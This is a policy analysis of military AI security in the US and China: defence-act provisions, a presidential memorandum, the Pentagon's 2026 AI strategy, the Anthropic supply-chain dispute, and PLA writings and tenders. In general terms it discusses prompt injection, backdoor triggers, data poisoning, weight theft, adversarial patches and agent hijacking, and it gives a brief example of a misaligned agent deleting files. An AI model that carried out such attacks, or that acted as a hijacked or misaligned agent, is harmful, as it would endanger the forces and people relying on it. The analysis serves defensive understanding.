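Congress and the Pentagon's leaders may agree more on security than on any other part of AI governance. Lawfare notes that in January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defined responsible AI partly as AI "employed securely", but it doubts that the department will carry out other parts of the act with as much attention to safety as the text suggests.

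### What contractors will have to do

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) extends the duty to companies. It requires the secretary to write a framework of physical and cybersecurity standards, and then change the Pentagon's purchasing rules so that contractors have to follow it. The framework applies to any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts AI for the department. These companies must protect assets including the model's weights, source code, training data and training methods, and the software that tests whether the model is trustworthy. The framework must cover insiders, counterfeit parts, poisoned data, tampering and theft, and how companies monitor their systems and report incidents.

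Protection should be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would do. The most capable AI systems interest the strongest attackers, so the strictest requirements must give them protection similar to that of national security systems, which are the government's own computers for intelligence, command and weapons. This would be a large step for OpenAI and Anthropic, which reportedly reach RAND's third security level at best.

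Congress also told the secretary to weigh the security benefits of each requirement against the drawbacks of slowing AI development. The secretary doesn't have to prefer speed, but delays are easier to document than security benefits. Suppose that keeping a contractor's weights on an isolated network would delay each new model by a month and cut the yearly chance of theft from 10 to 4 percent. The company could document the delay with its development schedule, but the six-point reduction would be an estimate, and RAND's experts disagreed widely about what would stop a leading state. A company that opposed the requirement would therefore find it easy to dispute the benefit and defend its claim about the delay.

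Another weakness is that the section sets no deadline for finishing the framework or changing the purchasing rules. It requires only a progress update to Congress within 180 days, and contractors have no new duties under it until the rules change.

AI security requirements will probably reach contractors through an existing scheme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). Companies use it to show that they protect the government's information on their own computers. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that Congress wants the Pentagon to build the AI framework into both this scheme and the purchasing rules. In the scheme's first phase, which began in November 2025, contractors mostly assess themselves. Phase II would have required many of them to pass an outside assessor's inspection, starting on 10 November 2026. The Pentagon suspended Phase II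 on 13 July, according to the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

The suspension does not repeal section 1513, and contractors must still keep the promises in their contracts. But the Pentagon would now be adding AI requirements to a scheme that lacks its planned outside check. A company that assesses itself may honestly report good security without knowing that a thief has copied its model weights.

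Other parts of the act could strengthen or weaken AI security. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists mandatory timelines for officials who authorize cloud services, which will speed up approvals but leave less time to examine an unfamiliar model. It also lists a ban on eliminating certain cyber red teams that support operational tests, unless the secretary first gives Congress a formal certification. The National Security Agency must write guidance on defending AI against theft and sabotage by foreign states.

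### The ban on certain foreign models

In section 1532, Congress barred the Pentagon from using or buying some AI because of where it comes from. According to the Congressional Research Service, the ban covers DeepSeek and High Flyer, the investment firm behind it, along with AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The secretary can waive the ban case by case for research, training and evaluation, and for work such as counterterrorism and counterintelligence. A red team can therefore get permission to study a Chinese model to learn how to defeat it. Another section orders DeepSeek removed from the intelligence agencies' systems.

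Banning AI models by country of origin makes sense where testing is weak. A rival government could order one of its companies to plant a backdoor, and no test can show that a model has none. Officials can, however, quickly check a supplier's nationality.

A ban based on nationality is less reliable when anyone can download a model's weights. An American firm could fine-tune a Chinese model and sell the result under its own name, and the buyer would find out only if the firm declared it in a component inventory. Staff might also use a barred model without telling anyone. Congress seems to have expected this, since the report it ordered under section 1512 must assess the risks of "unauthorized" AI software, including models from companies in foreign countries of concern. The ban also doesn't protect against a permitted American model that an enemy has poisoned through web pages or a labelling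 contractor.

### What the president's memorandum added

NSPM-11, which the White House issued on 5 June 2026, organises national security AI policy under four headings: adoption, adaptation, assurance and accountability. Under assurance, agencies must make sure their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Steerable means its makers can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives, and controllable means people can monitor and correct it. Agencies must also use testing and other security measures to protect the systems.

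The most specific demand is that agencies ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can block, disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The White House wrote this three months after the dispute over Anthropic's limits on military use, and it is clearly aimed at vendors that can switch off their models.

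The government can enforce the rule against a vendor by keeping its own copy of the weights on its own network, which the company cannot connect to. The company then can no longer see an attack or send an urgent repair by itself. Government staff have to watch for misuse and approve each update quickly, because an enemy can exploit a known weakness while the repair waits for approval.

The rule requires more protection against an adversary than anyone can deliver, because a contract doesn't bind an enemy and some attacks cannot be prevented by "other means". For example, anyone with a patterned board can degrade a camera-based detector, at least at short range. Since no vision system would otherwise comply, officials will have to read the rule as covering only remote shutdown, intrusion and tampering, which isolation, signed updates and access controls can largely prevent.

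The memorandum also requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies, including subcontractors. This applies to all four headings, so a company could lose its contracts for withholding a model as well as for securing it badly. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to one year and must report each one to two White House advisers within 30 days. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the four headings are likely to become contract requirements.

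NSPM-11 replaced a Biden administration memorandum that was accompanied by a framework listing prohibited and high-risk uses of AI. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) noted that the framework was still in force in December 2025 and that Congress had not ordered a similar list for the Pentagon. Because NSPM-11 also rescinded that memorandum's "associated guidance", the list is presumably no longer in force.

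### Weapons that choose their own targets

Suppose the Army now puts the vehicle detector on a drone that finds and attacks vehicles without human approval. The drone is then an autonomous weapon, so the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) applies. This directive deals with deception more directly than any of the Pentagon's other general rules.

The directive requires tests to show that the weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Designers must make the AI resilient to adversarial attacks and spoofing, and fit anti-tamper mechanisms that match the harm an outsider could do by interfering with the weapon. The directive's definition of failure includes failures caused by decoys, jamming, enemy cyberattacks and infiltration of the supply chain. A drone that attacks a decoy tank has therefore failed,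 even if every component worked as intended.

Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. The officials verify, among other things, that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms or the expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The directive gives no threshold, but routine retraining every four weeks would probably not require a new review, while a new enemy patch that hid half of all vehicles arguably would.

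As in the ordinary approval process, the standard leaves room for judgement. Minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels", not the lowest possible level, while still achieving the mission. The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress drafted a measure that would require the secretary to report each waiver to the defence committees within 30 days, with the reason and expected duration, according to a summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

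The directive exempts some systems from senior review and does not cover others at all. Weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, and some supervised defences for bases, ships and vehicles, must meet the design and testing rules but do not need the senior review. The directive does not cover unarmed drones, cyber tools or the Army's network-defence agents. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, which probably includes the headquarters server, although its marks on the map may lead to a strike just as the drone does.

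### What the government has delivered

The act and the memorandum together set a series of deadlines in 2026.

| Requirement | Source | Due | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI cybersecurity policy for the whole department | Section 1512 | 16 June | The Pentagon does not appear to have announced one |
| Progress update on contractor requirements | Section 1513 | 16 June | Goes to the defence committees of Congress |
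| Review of the department's AI security | Section 1512 | 31 August | Goes to the two armed services committees, with no duty to publish |
| Revised Directive 3000.09 | NSPM-11 | 3 September | Still pending in late July, with no sign of a new version since |
| Baseline AI security practices | NSPM-11 | 3 October | Goes to White House officials for review before publication |
| Standard test methods | NSPM-11 | 3 October | Same review, and some parts may stay classified |

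The department-wide policy is the most important of these because Congress ordered the Pentagon to implement it as well as write it. A policy that thousands of staff and contractors must follow is hard to keep from public view, so the lack of public information about it suggests that it is late, although the Pentagon could have circulated it internally. The department did put a related document into effect on 8 September. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed it on 31 August. It covers the use of AI to write software, not the protection of AI systems against attack.

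The lack of public news is much weaker evidence of a missed deadline for the report to Congress and the two items due in October, because the government could have delivered all three on time without the public learning of it. The report still matters a good deal because it must identify gaps in the department's defences and any further money or powers the department needs. Lawmakers who have it know more than outsiders can about whether the current rules work.

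The revision of Directive 3000.09 should be easier to notice, since the Pentagon published the 2023 version. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, described the revision as still pending on 24 July. Crowell & Moring had warned in June that it could radically change the American approach to AI in war. The passages on adaptive adversaries, spoofing and anti-tamper design matter most for security. A faster review process need not make the weapons easier to deceive if the revision keeps these passages. Without them, a drone that works well only when nobody is trying to deceive it could meet the remaining requirements.

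Until new documents appear, programme managers can work from the 2023 directive, the 2025 guide and the ordinary authorization process. The two sections of the act and the memorandum set no penalty for missing a deadline. The department can also relax many of its own rules, some through a Barrier Removal Board, but only Congress can change a statute.

Compliance with existing guidance is also uneven. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a report on the Pentagon's AI projects. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that, according to officials, some weapons and other projects do not always adhere closely to the department's AI guidelines. Those guidelines cover much more than security, so the finding is only indirect evidence about protection against attack.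 Still, it is a reason not to assume that Pentagon systems have the controls described in the department's guides.

Basumallik and colleagues describe the annual defence act as one of the few bills that must pass every year. Lawmakers could use the next one, the 2027 act, to give section 1513 a completion date or to withhold money until the overdue policy is issued. In the 2026 act, they similarly limited spending on a programme to connect the services' command networks until the secretary produced a framework for measuring its progress.

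## How much risk the United States accepts in practice

American rules on AI security leave officials a good deal of discretion, and on 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told them how to use it. His six-page memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force and called military AI a race in which "speed wins". The Pentagon has since moved more slowly than he demanded, and it has tolerated errors in its models far more readily than limits set by one American vendor.

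### The January 2026 strategy

The memo's best-known order requires the Pentagon's chief AI office to arrange with vendors to deploy the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Buyers must treat meeting that deadline as a "primary procurement criterion". A vendor that needs three months to prepare a model for a classified network is therefore at a disadvantage, even if it spends that time on security.

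The AI office must also report every month on how fast seven "pace-setting projects" deploy and update their tools. These projects include GenAI.mil, the staff portal, and Agent Network, which develops agents for everything from campaign planning to strikes. In Swarm Forge, another of the seven, combat units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with and against AI. Future funding depends mainly on how much people use the tools and how much the tools help their missions. Hegseth did not order a matching measure of security, such as how often a red team breaks a tool. If a manager delays a launch by a month to fix a prompt-injection weakness, the monthly report will show the delay but not the security benefit.

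A Barrier Removal Board, set up by the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth listed authorizations to operate, testing and certification among the possible "blockers", and told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war". The board cannot waive the security policy that Congress ordered in section 1512 of the defence act, but its power appears to cover the department's own directive on autonomous weapons. Hegseth did not require the board to publish its waivers, so outsiders may never learn which tests it has removed.

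The memo also gave the department 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts. Under such terms, a vendor cannot forbid a use that the law allows.

One of Hegseth's orders should improve security by requiring programme managers to buy modular systems, in which another company can replace a component without the original contractor's help. A force that discovers a backdoor in a model could then replace the model much faster than the Pentagon could replace Claude.

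### What "imperfect alignment" leaves out

Hegseth wrote in the memo that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he did not define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers and users intend, so an agent that deletes files to finish a task sooner is imperfectly aligned. The sentence comes from a passage about cycle times, so Hegseth may also have meant agreement among the department's offices.

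Neither meaning covers an enemy's attacks. A well-aligned model can still miss a lorry under a patterned board, and a thief can still copy its weights. The memo does not mention adversarial attacks, poisoned data or stolen weights, although a classified annex may. Its main case for speed against an enemy is that forces should release updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". Fast updates do help drones, because their opponents keep changing their camouflage.

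The judgement is also too general, because the same preference for speed cannot be right for both drones and office assistants. If a new drone works five times as often as its predecessor, delaying it by a month can lead to soldiers' deaths. The same delay to an office assistant wastes some staff time, whereas an assistant that leaks secret files does damage that no update can undo.

### Which risks the Pentagon tolerates

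The Pentagon's rules and actions suggest very different levels of risk tolerance for different dangers.

| Risk | What the Pentagon does | Apparent tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Late delivery | Sets a 30-day target and demands monthly speed reports | Very low |
| Model errors and thin testing | Lets the board waive its testing rules; has halved its central test office | High |
| AI from China, Russia, Iran or North Korea | Applies a ban set by Congress, with case-by-case waivers | Low |
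| A vendor's limits on lawful use | Demands new contract terms; has excluded Anthropic | Very low |
| Enemy deception of a model | Requires tests for autonomous weapons, but sets few specific demands for other AI | Unclear |

A foreign backdoor or a vendor's refusal could disable every copy of a model at once, which is a reasonable argument for tolerating foreign components and vendor limits less than ordinary model errors. An enemy's deception can also affect every copy, so by the same argument the Pentagon should tolerate very little risk of it. Convenience may better explain why the Pentagon is stricter about foreign components and vendor limits, since an official can check a supplier's nationality or a contract clause in minutes, while a red team needs weeks to find out how easily an enemy can fool a model.

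### The dispute with Anthropic

Before the dispute, the Pentagon had treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

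In autumn 2025, during talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits. The company agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", and gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

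The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws. On 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about a draft contract, "I think we are very close here". They did not reach a deal, and the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Claude. The Pentagon planned to keep using Claude in wartime even though Michael had just called it an unacceptable threat to national security. Either officials did not expect sabotage, or they depended on Claude too much to remove it immediately.

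Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in the two prohibited uses, mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon objected to giving a vendor a say in operations. Michael said Anthropic had proposed in December that the Pentagon call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He also said an Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that the company might disable its software. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to that use.

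Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a court brief supporting the government, makes the general case for the Pentagon in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He argues that a vendor creates "operational uncertainty" if it keeps control over lawful military uses of technology that missions depend on. This is a security concern because AI security includes availability, and the military loses the use of a model in combat whether the model refuses an order or an enemy switches it off.

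Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough for weapons that kill without human control, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor. The company's best evidence was that it could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model it had delivered. The government did not rebut this, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

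Kane and Chaudhry see several problems with letting a company set such policy, but they think the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim to be the sole judge of how to use these models. They also warn that the Pentagon now has an incentive to choose vendors that impose fewer constraints, while it cannot independently verify what any vendor delivers.

### Two courts and two definitions of supply-chain risk

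The courts have disagreed because the two laws define supply-chain risk differently. One, a 2010 law, concerns an "adversary" who may "sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions in March, and on 27 August she ruled that Anthropic did not fit the 2010 law's definition and that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The ruling also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

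The other law dates from 2018 and covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review designations under this law. In April the court declined to suspend Anthropic's designation, weighing a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interference in an active war, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. On 25 September it upheld the designation two to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down during important operations.

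The majority also answered the argument that Anthropic has no remote switch. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the judges as saying that Anthropic shapes each new version in training, and that the Pentagon cannot use AI systems "trapped in amber". This is a better security argument than the one about backdoors. The 30-day target makes it stronger, because a force that accepts every new version has to trust the vendor's training each time, instead of once for a model it keeps for two years.

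But the same argument applies to every other vendor, and the usual remedy is to test each version of a model. The district court found that the department and outside cloud providers already tested Claude this way, without Anthropic's supervision. Such tests should easily catch a model that refuses ordinary military requests, because testers can send it thousands of such requests. Finding behaviour that depends on a hidden trigger is much harder, whichever company built the model.

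Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law applied only to intentionally subversive or deceptive acts, which would exclude a contractor's open enforcement of its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. CCIA, a technology trade group that backed Anthropic in court, says in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling increases uncertainty for contractors generally. Vendors may become less willing to write a model's limitations into a contract, and the Pentagon would then lose useful warnings.

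On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and by 20 November the court had not decided. That day, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) predicted that the court would agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The designation under the 2018 law still excludes Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain. But press reports cited by Judge Lin indicate that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's newer Mythos model in April, so parts of the government apparently considered the company's technology worth the risk.

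### From one vendor to eight

On 1 May, with Anthropic on its way out, the Pentagon increased the number of frontier AI vendors approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. This made the Pentagon less dependent on any one company but gave it far more models to test.

If each vendor released a new model every three months, the Pentagon would receive 32 models a year instead of four, or one every 11 days. Automated tests could do much of the work. If three red-teamers also spent 20 working days attacking each model, the total would be 1,920 working days a year, or about nine full-time jobs. Skilled red-teamers are scarce, but the Pentagon could afford to employ nine.

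Timing is a bigger problem. Twenty working days take four weeks, so the testers would finish on day 28 of the 30 allowed, leaving two days to fix what they found and test the fixes. The Pentagon could ease this by requiring vendors to hand over models before public release, or by allowing new models to be used for office work on day 30 but for targeting only after the red team has finished.

### What fielding can teach

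Hegseth justifies speed by arguing that people learn more from using a tool than from reviewing it on paper. The memo calls for putting AI in operators' hands, collecting their feedback "within days not years", and letting failure speed up learning. Even Kane and Chaudhry think removing many of the old barriers was long overdue. They report that an authorization to operate can take 12 to 18 months, by which time a commercial model is several versions out of date.

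The Pentagon has put its tools into use, as the user numbers for GenAI.mil show. By July a task force was also using the portal to streamline work in units such as the 82nd Airborne Division (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*).

Such wide use can reveal faults that testers would miss. Suppose a fault affects one session in 100,000. A test of 3,000 prompts has only a 3 percent chance of finding it, but half a million daily users with one session each would meet it about five times a day. Wide use helps only if users notice the fault. They will report a garbled memo, but if a planted document makes an assistant leave enemy guns out of a summary, the summary will still look fine. A million sessions may also pass without anyone typing a backdoor's trigger. So fielding is a good way to find ordinary faults but a poor way to find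 attacks, unless red teams also attack the tools while people are using them. Swarm Forge could do this if its units attack each other's AI.

The old approval process also still causes delays. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil only on 31 August, almost nine months after the portal opened. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*, calls their arrival "long-anticipated". Kane and Chaudhry cite a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers in which nobody reported getting an authorization in under six months. New versions of a model can become available faster in an already approved system, but 30 days looks unrealistic for a new vendor.

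The Pentagon therefore takes less risk through haste than the memo suggests, but slow approval does not ensure careful testing, because a model's authorization can take a year without anyone testing it with adversarial inputs.

### Whether testing kept up

Kane and Chaudhry argued in August that the Pentagon had expanded its use of AI but not its capacity to evaluate it. The department's Responsible AI Office began building clearer test processes in the spring, then lost staff to a resignation scheme and a return-to-office order. The Pentagon had also missed the deadlines for setting up the testing sandbox, evaluation team and governance subcommittee that Congress had authorised.

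The little public data on accuracy supports their concern. In Army tests in 2024, Maven correctly identified 60 percent of objects, while human analysts identified 84 percent. Maven has probably improved since, but the Pentagon has published no newer comparison. Intelligence officials have set a goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with Maven, or one every 3.6 seconds.

The court record describes independent tests of every new Claude model, so Kane and Chaudhry overstate when they write that the Pentagon relies on vendors to assess their own products. The Pentagon also asked companies in March for a common test harness, and the president's June memorandum ordered standard test methods. But these are plans to build testing capacity, and practice still seems to lag. The Government Accountability Office found in October that some projects do not always follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines.

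Hegseth had ordered all seven pace-setting projects to hold a first demonstration with users within six months, by 9 July. Kane and Chaudhry write that the Pentagon missed this deadline and made no statements about the projects' status, but their claim needs more qualification. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reported on 26 June that the department had launched one of the seven, and included comments from the department's AI chief. GenAI.mil, another of the seven, already had a very large number of users. However, the launch was not the demonstration Hegseth had ordered, and GenAI.mil's popularity does not show that it can withstand attack.

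Kane and Chaudhry also cite a warning from 2003, when American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely automatically, and their operators had learned to trust them. The case only partly supports the critics, because decades of testing had not prevented the accidents, but it does show that people can die when a force learns a lesson in combat.

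They propose a compromise in which new models would get provisional security approval quickly and be monitored continuously afterwards, but a separate, independent evaluation would remain compulsory. Testers would check for prompt injection and compare the models' target recognition with that of human analysts. Office staff could then get a chatbot within weeks, but a model that had not been compared with analysts could not be used for targeting. If models had to match the analysts to pass, Maven would have failed on its 2024 figures.

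## How much risk China accepts

Critics of the Pentagon can cite accuracy figures for Maven, though these date from 2024. Nobody has published comparable figures for any AI system of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. Outsiders have to judge the PLA's risk tolerance from what Chinese officers and engineers write about AI and from some of the tenders in which PLA units ask companies for it. They can see very little of what the units use. The officers and engineers are cautious and know how an enemy could attack AI, but the units buying it often want results within months.

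### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese doctrine divides military modernization into overlapping phases. Mechanization brings in machines, informatization adds networks and data, and intelligentization adds AI. Xi Jinping told the PLA in 2017 to speed up intelligentization. *Codifying intelligentized warfare* (Mayer, 2025) reports that by 2020 a strategy text from China's National Defense University treated "intelligentized warfare" as the dominant form of future conflict.

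The phrase broadly means using AI to combine information, decide and strike faster and more precisely than the enemy. The PLA links it to system destruction warfare, in which a force tries to paralyse its enemy by attacking sensors, communication networks and command systems. The PLA therefore has good reason to expect similar attacks on its own systems.

Military AI attracts China partly because it offers a chance to overtake the United States. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) found that most of the Chinese experts studied thought the United States was ahead in military AI, while some American officials have feared that China is ahead. Both sides therefore feel pressure to catch up.

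### What Chinese experts write about attacks on AI

Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), read 130 Chinese-language journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and focused on the 59 that discussed obstacles. PLA officers or researchers wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics outside the PLA 12. The other 11 were by people with different or unknown affiliations.

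The authors knew the main ways to attack AI and warned that an enemy could fool neural networks with specially designed inputs, contaminate training data and tamper with algorithms. Some observed that data becomes harder to protect as a force holds more of it, and that a force may not know whether an intruder is already in its networks. Others worried that camouflage and false targets would deceive Chinese sensors.

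They also acknowledged problems with the PLA's data. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy complained that staff record some military data on paper and rarely digitise it. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, and its exercises are less intense than combat. Some pointed out that even in a war, enemy deception would make the data hard to label correctly. A model trained on Chinese exercises may therefore not be exposed to serious deception until it is first used in battle.

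Their complaints about testing resemble those of the Pentagon's critics. They say that nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every scenario, that trials are expensive, and that China lacks test standards for intelligent weapons. They proposed standard datasets for testing AI-enabled missiles, dedicated test sites for uncrewed equipment, and rigorous tests of each component before engineers connect it to others. To protect networks, they recommended zero-trust designs and blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter unnoticed. Like a digital signature, blockchain cannot show whether a file was compromised before it was recorded.

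Bresnick chose articles that discuss obstacles, so the study is good evidence of what Chinese experts worry about but not of how worried the PLA is as a whole. These experts may not know about secret progress, and censorship may have kept out the harshest criticism. Bresnick also treated recommendations as signs of weakness, because openly criticising the PLA can damage a career.

In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) studied more official material from the PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The paper published about 370 articles on military theory in 2023, and 132 of them dealt with the military use of AI. Takagi, a Japanese army colonel, concluded that the PLA was "deeply aware" of AI's dangers. Its writers warned that an enemy could contaminate training data, that camouflage would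 mix false data with true, and that weapons could escape human control.

Some in China were willing to bet on AI despite the risks. One argument was that AI may make many of the old problems of conventional warfare irrelevant, just as cars ended the problem of horse manure on London's streets in the early 20th century by replacing horses. The comparison is a poor guide to security because it leaves out the enemy, who will adapt to AI.

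### Party control and distrust of officers

The PLA is the armed force of the Chinese Communist Party, and Xi chairs the commission that commands it. A leader who wants to keep decisions at the top has reason to stop machines from acting alone and junior officers from acting on a machine's advice. Chen's *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander* describes an AI "commander" that runs virtual war games but is confined to its laboratory, and notes that China forbids AI to lead the armed forces. Bresnick's *China Bets Big on Military AI* suggests that the PLA's centralised decision-making could also keep it from making good use of AI decision support.

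But a leader who distrusts officers may prefer a machine's advice to theirs. Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) conclude in *China's Military AI Wish List* that the PLA values decision-support systems partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps.

Distrust extends to China's most senior generals. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of two of them, Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, leaving only two of the Central Military Commission's seven members, Xi and a career discipline inspector. Lim (2026) argues in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that Xi may be betting on AI to make up for the experience lost in the purges.

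Writers in the PLA Daily give that idea almost no support. Lim searched more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles from January 2018 to June 2026 for statements that a human commander keeps the final decision or responsibility. Articles containing such statements rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled over the same period, so most of the increase matches the growth in coverage of the subject. The newspaper prints nothing without authorisation, so its articles show the official line and may differ from what officers think or do.

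Purges can also corrupt the data that AI depends on. Suppose that 20 brigades each have 70 working vehicles out of 100, but their officers, out of fear, report 90. A planning system will show 1,800 vehicles as available when only 1,400 can move. This error occurs without any enemy attack, and testing the system against the official records will not reveal it. Lim argues that AI that relies on human reports inherits such distortions, whereas models that learn from cameras or sonar are far less exposed to them.

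The leadership knows that officers falsify reports. Disciplinary regulations issued at the end of 2025 warn against "fabricated training results". Lim also found some 340 PLA Daily articles on AI and the quality of its data, but none that connected false reporting under political pressure with the data that military AI needs. Perhaps writers are not allowed to make this connection in the commission's own newspaper. Engineers will find it hard to build checks against a problem they cannot openly discuss. An enemy's deception may also last longer in such a force, because officers who are afraid to contradict their superiors may be just as reluctant to contradict a machine that their superiors trust.

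### What PLA units ask companies to build

Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related tenders that PLA units published in 2023 and 2024. Units wanted software to recognise targets in satellite and drone images, find submarines, control more than 80 aircraft at once, predict political unrest and produce deepfakes. Most of the tenders reviewed had small budgets and short timelines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapon. The researchers interpret this as experimentation by a force that expects many of its projects to fail.

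Three months is very little time to build a system and test it thoroughly. Flying 300 test sorties at four a day would leave the contractor about two weeks to build the system. But a prototype does not need that much testing until a unit relies on it. Short contracts suggest recklessness only if prototypes go straight into service, and the tenders do not show whether they do.

In some tenders, units asked for AI tools for security: software to find backdoors in computer systems, decoys that lure intruders so that defenders can study them, deepfake detectors, and face recognition that resists spoofing. Probasco and colleagues describe no tender that asks a contractor to red-team an AI model or measure its accuracy under adversarial attack. Such tenders may exist, since the researchers did not count requests by type and could not see classified ones.

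Commercial language models quickly became part of this buying. In October 2025, a Reuters investigation found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that indicated the use of DeepSeek's models and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) found dozens of procurement documents in six months that called for DeepSeek, on a platform that posts around 25,000 notices a day. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes later requests by name, as does IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), which summarises a report by two US House committees.

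| Date | What the PLA wanted | Models and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AI for a military office network | GLM models from the company Zhipu, which staff could adapt locally |
| March 2025 | A cyber range for practising attacks | Had to work with DeepSeek and other large models |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | DeepSeek and Qwen |
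| August 2025 | Translation, document writing and flight-path analysis | DeepSeek |
| January 2026 | Servers for a command information system | Had to support work with both DeepSeek and Qwen |
| May 2026 | AI to develop software and agents | Four Chinese model families, all running on an internal network without internet access |

The condition in the May 2026 request is useful because it keeps a hijacked agent from sending secrets out, though it doesn't stop the agent from damaging files or distorting a summary. This matters particularly for DeepSeek, because agents built on its models were far easier to hijack in US government tests than agents built on American models.

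PLA specialists have doubts about DeepSeek. Cheung and Lau report that experts found its V3 model sometimes gave unstable or high-risk tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Defence institutes also complained that tests used samples too small to support firm conclusions. Other analysts feared data leaks and adversarial manipulation, partly because anyone can study some of the software.

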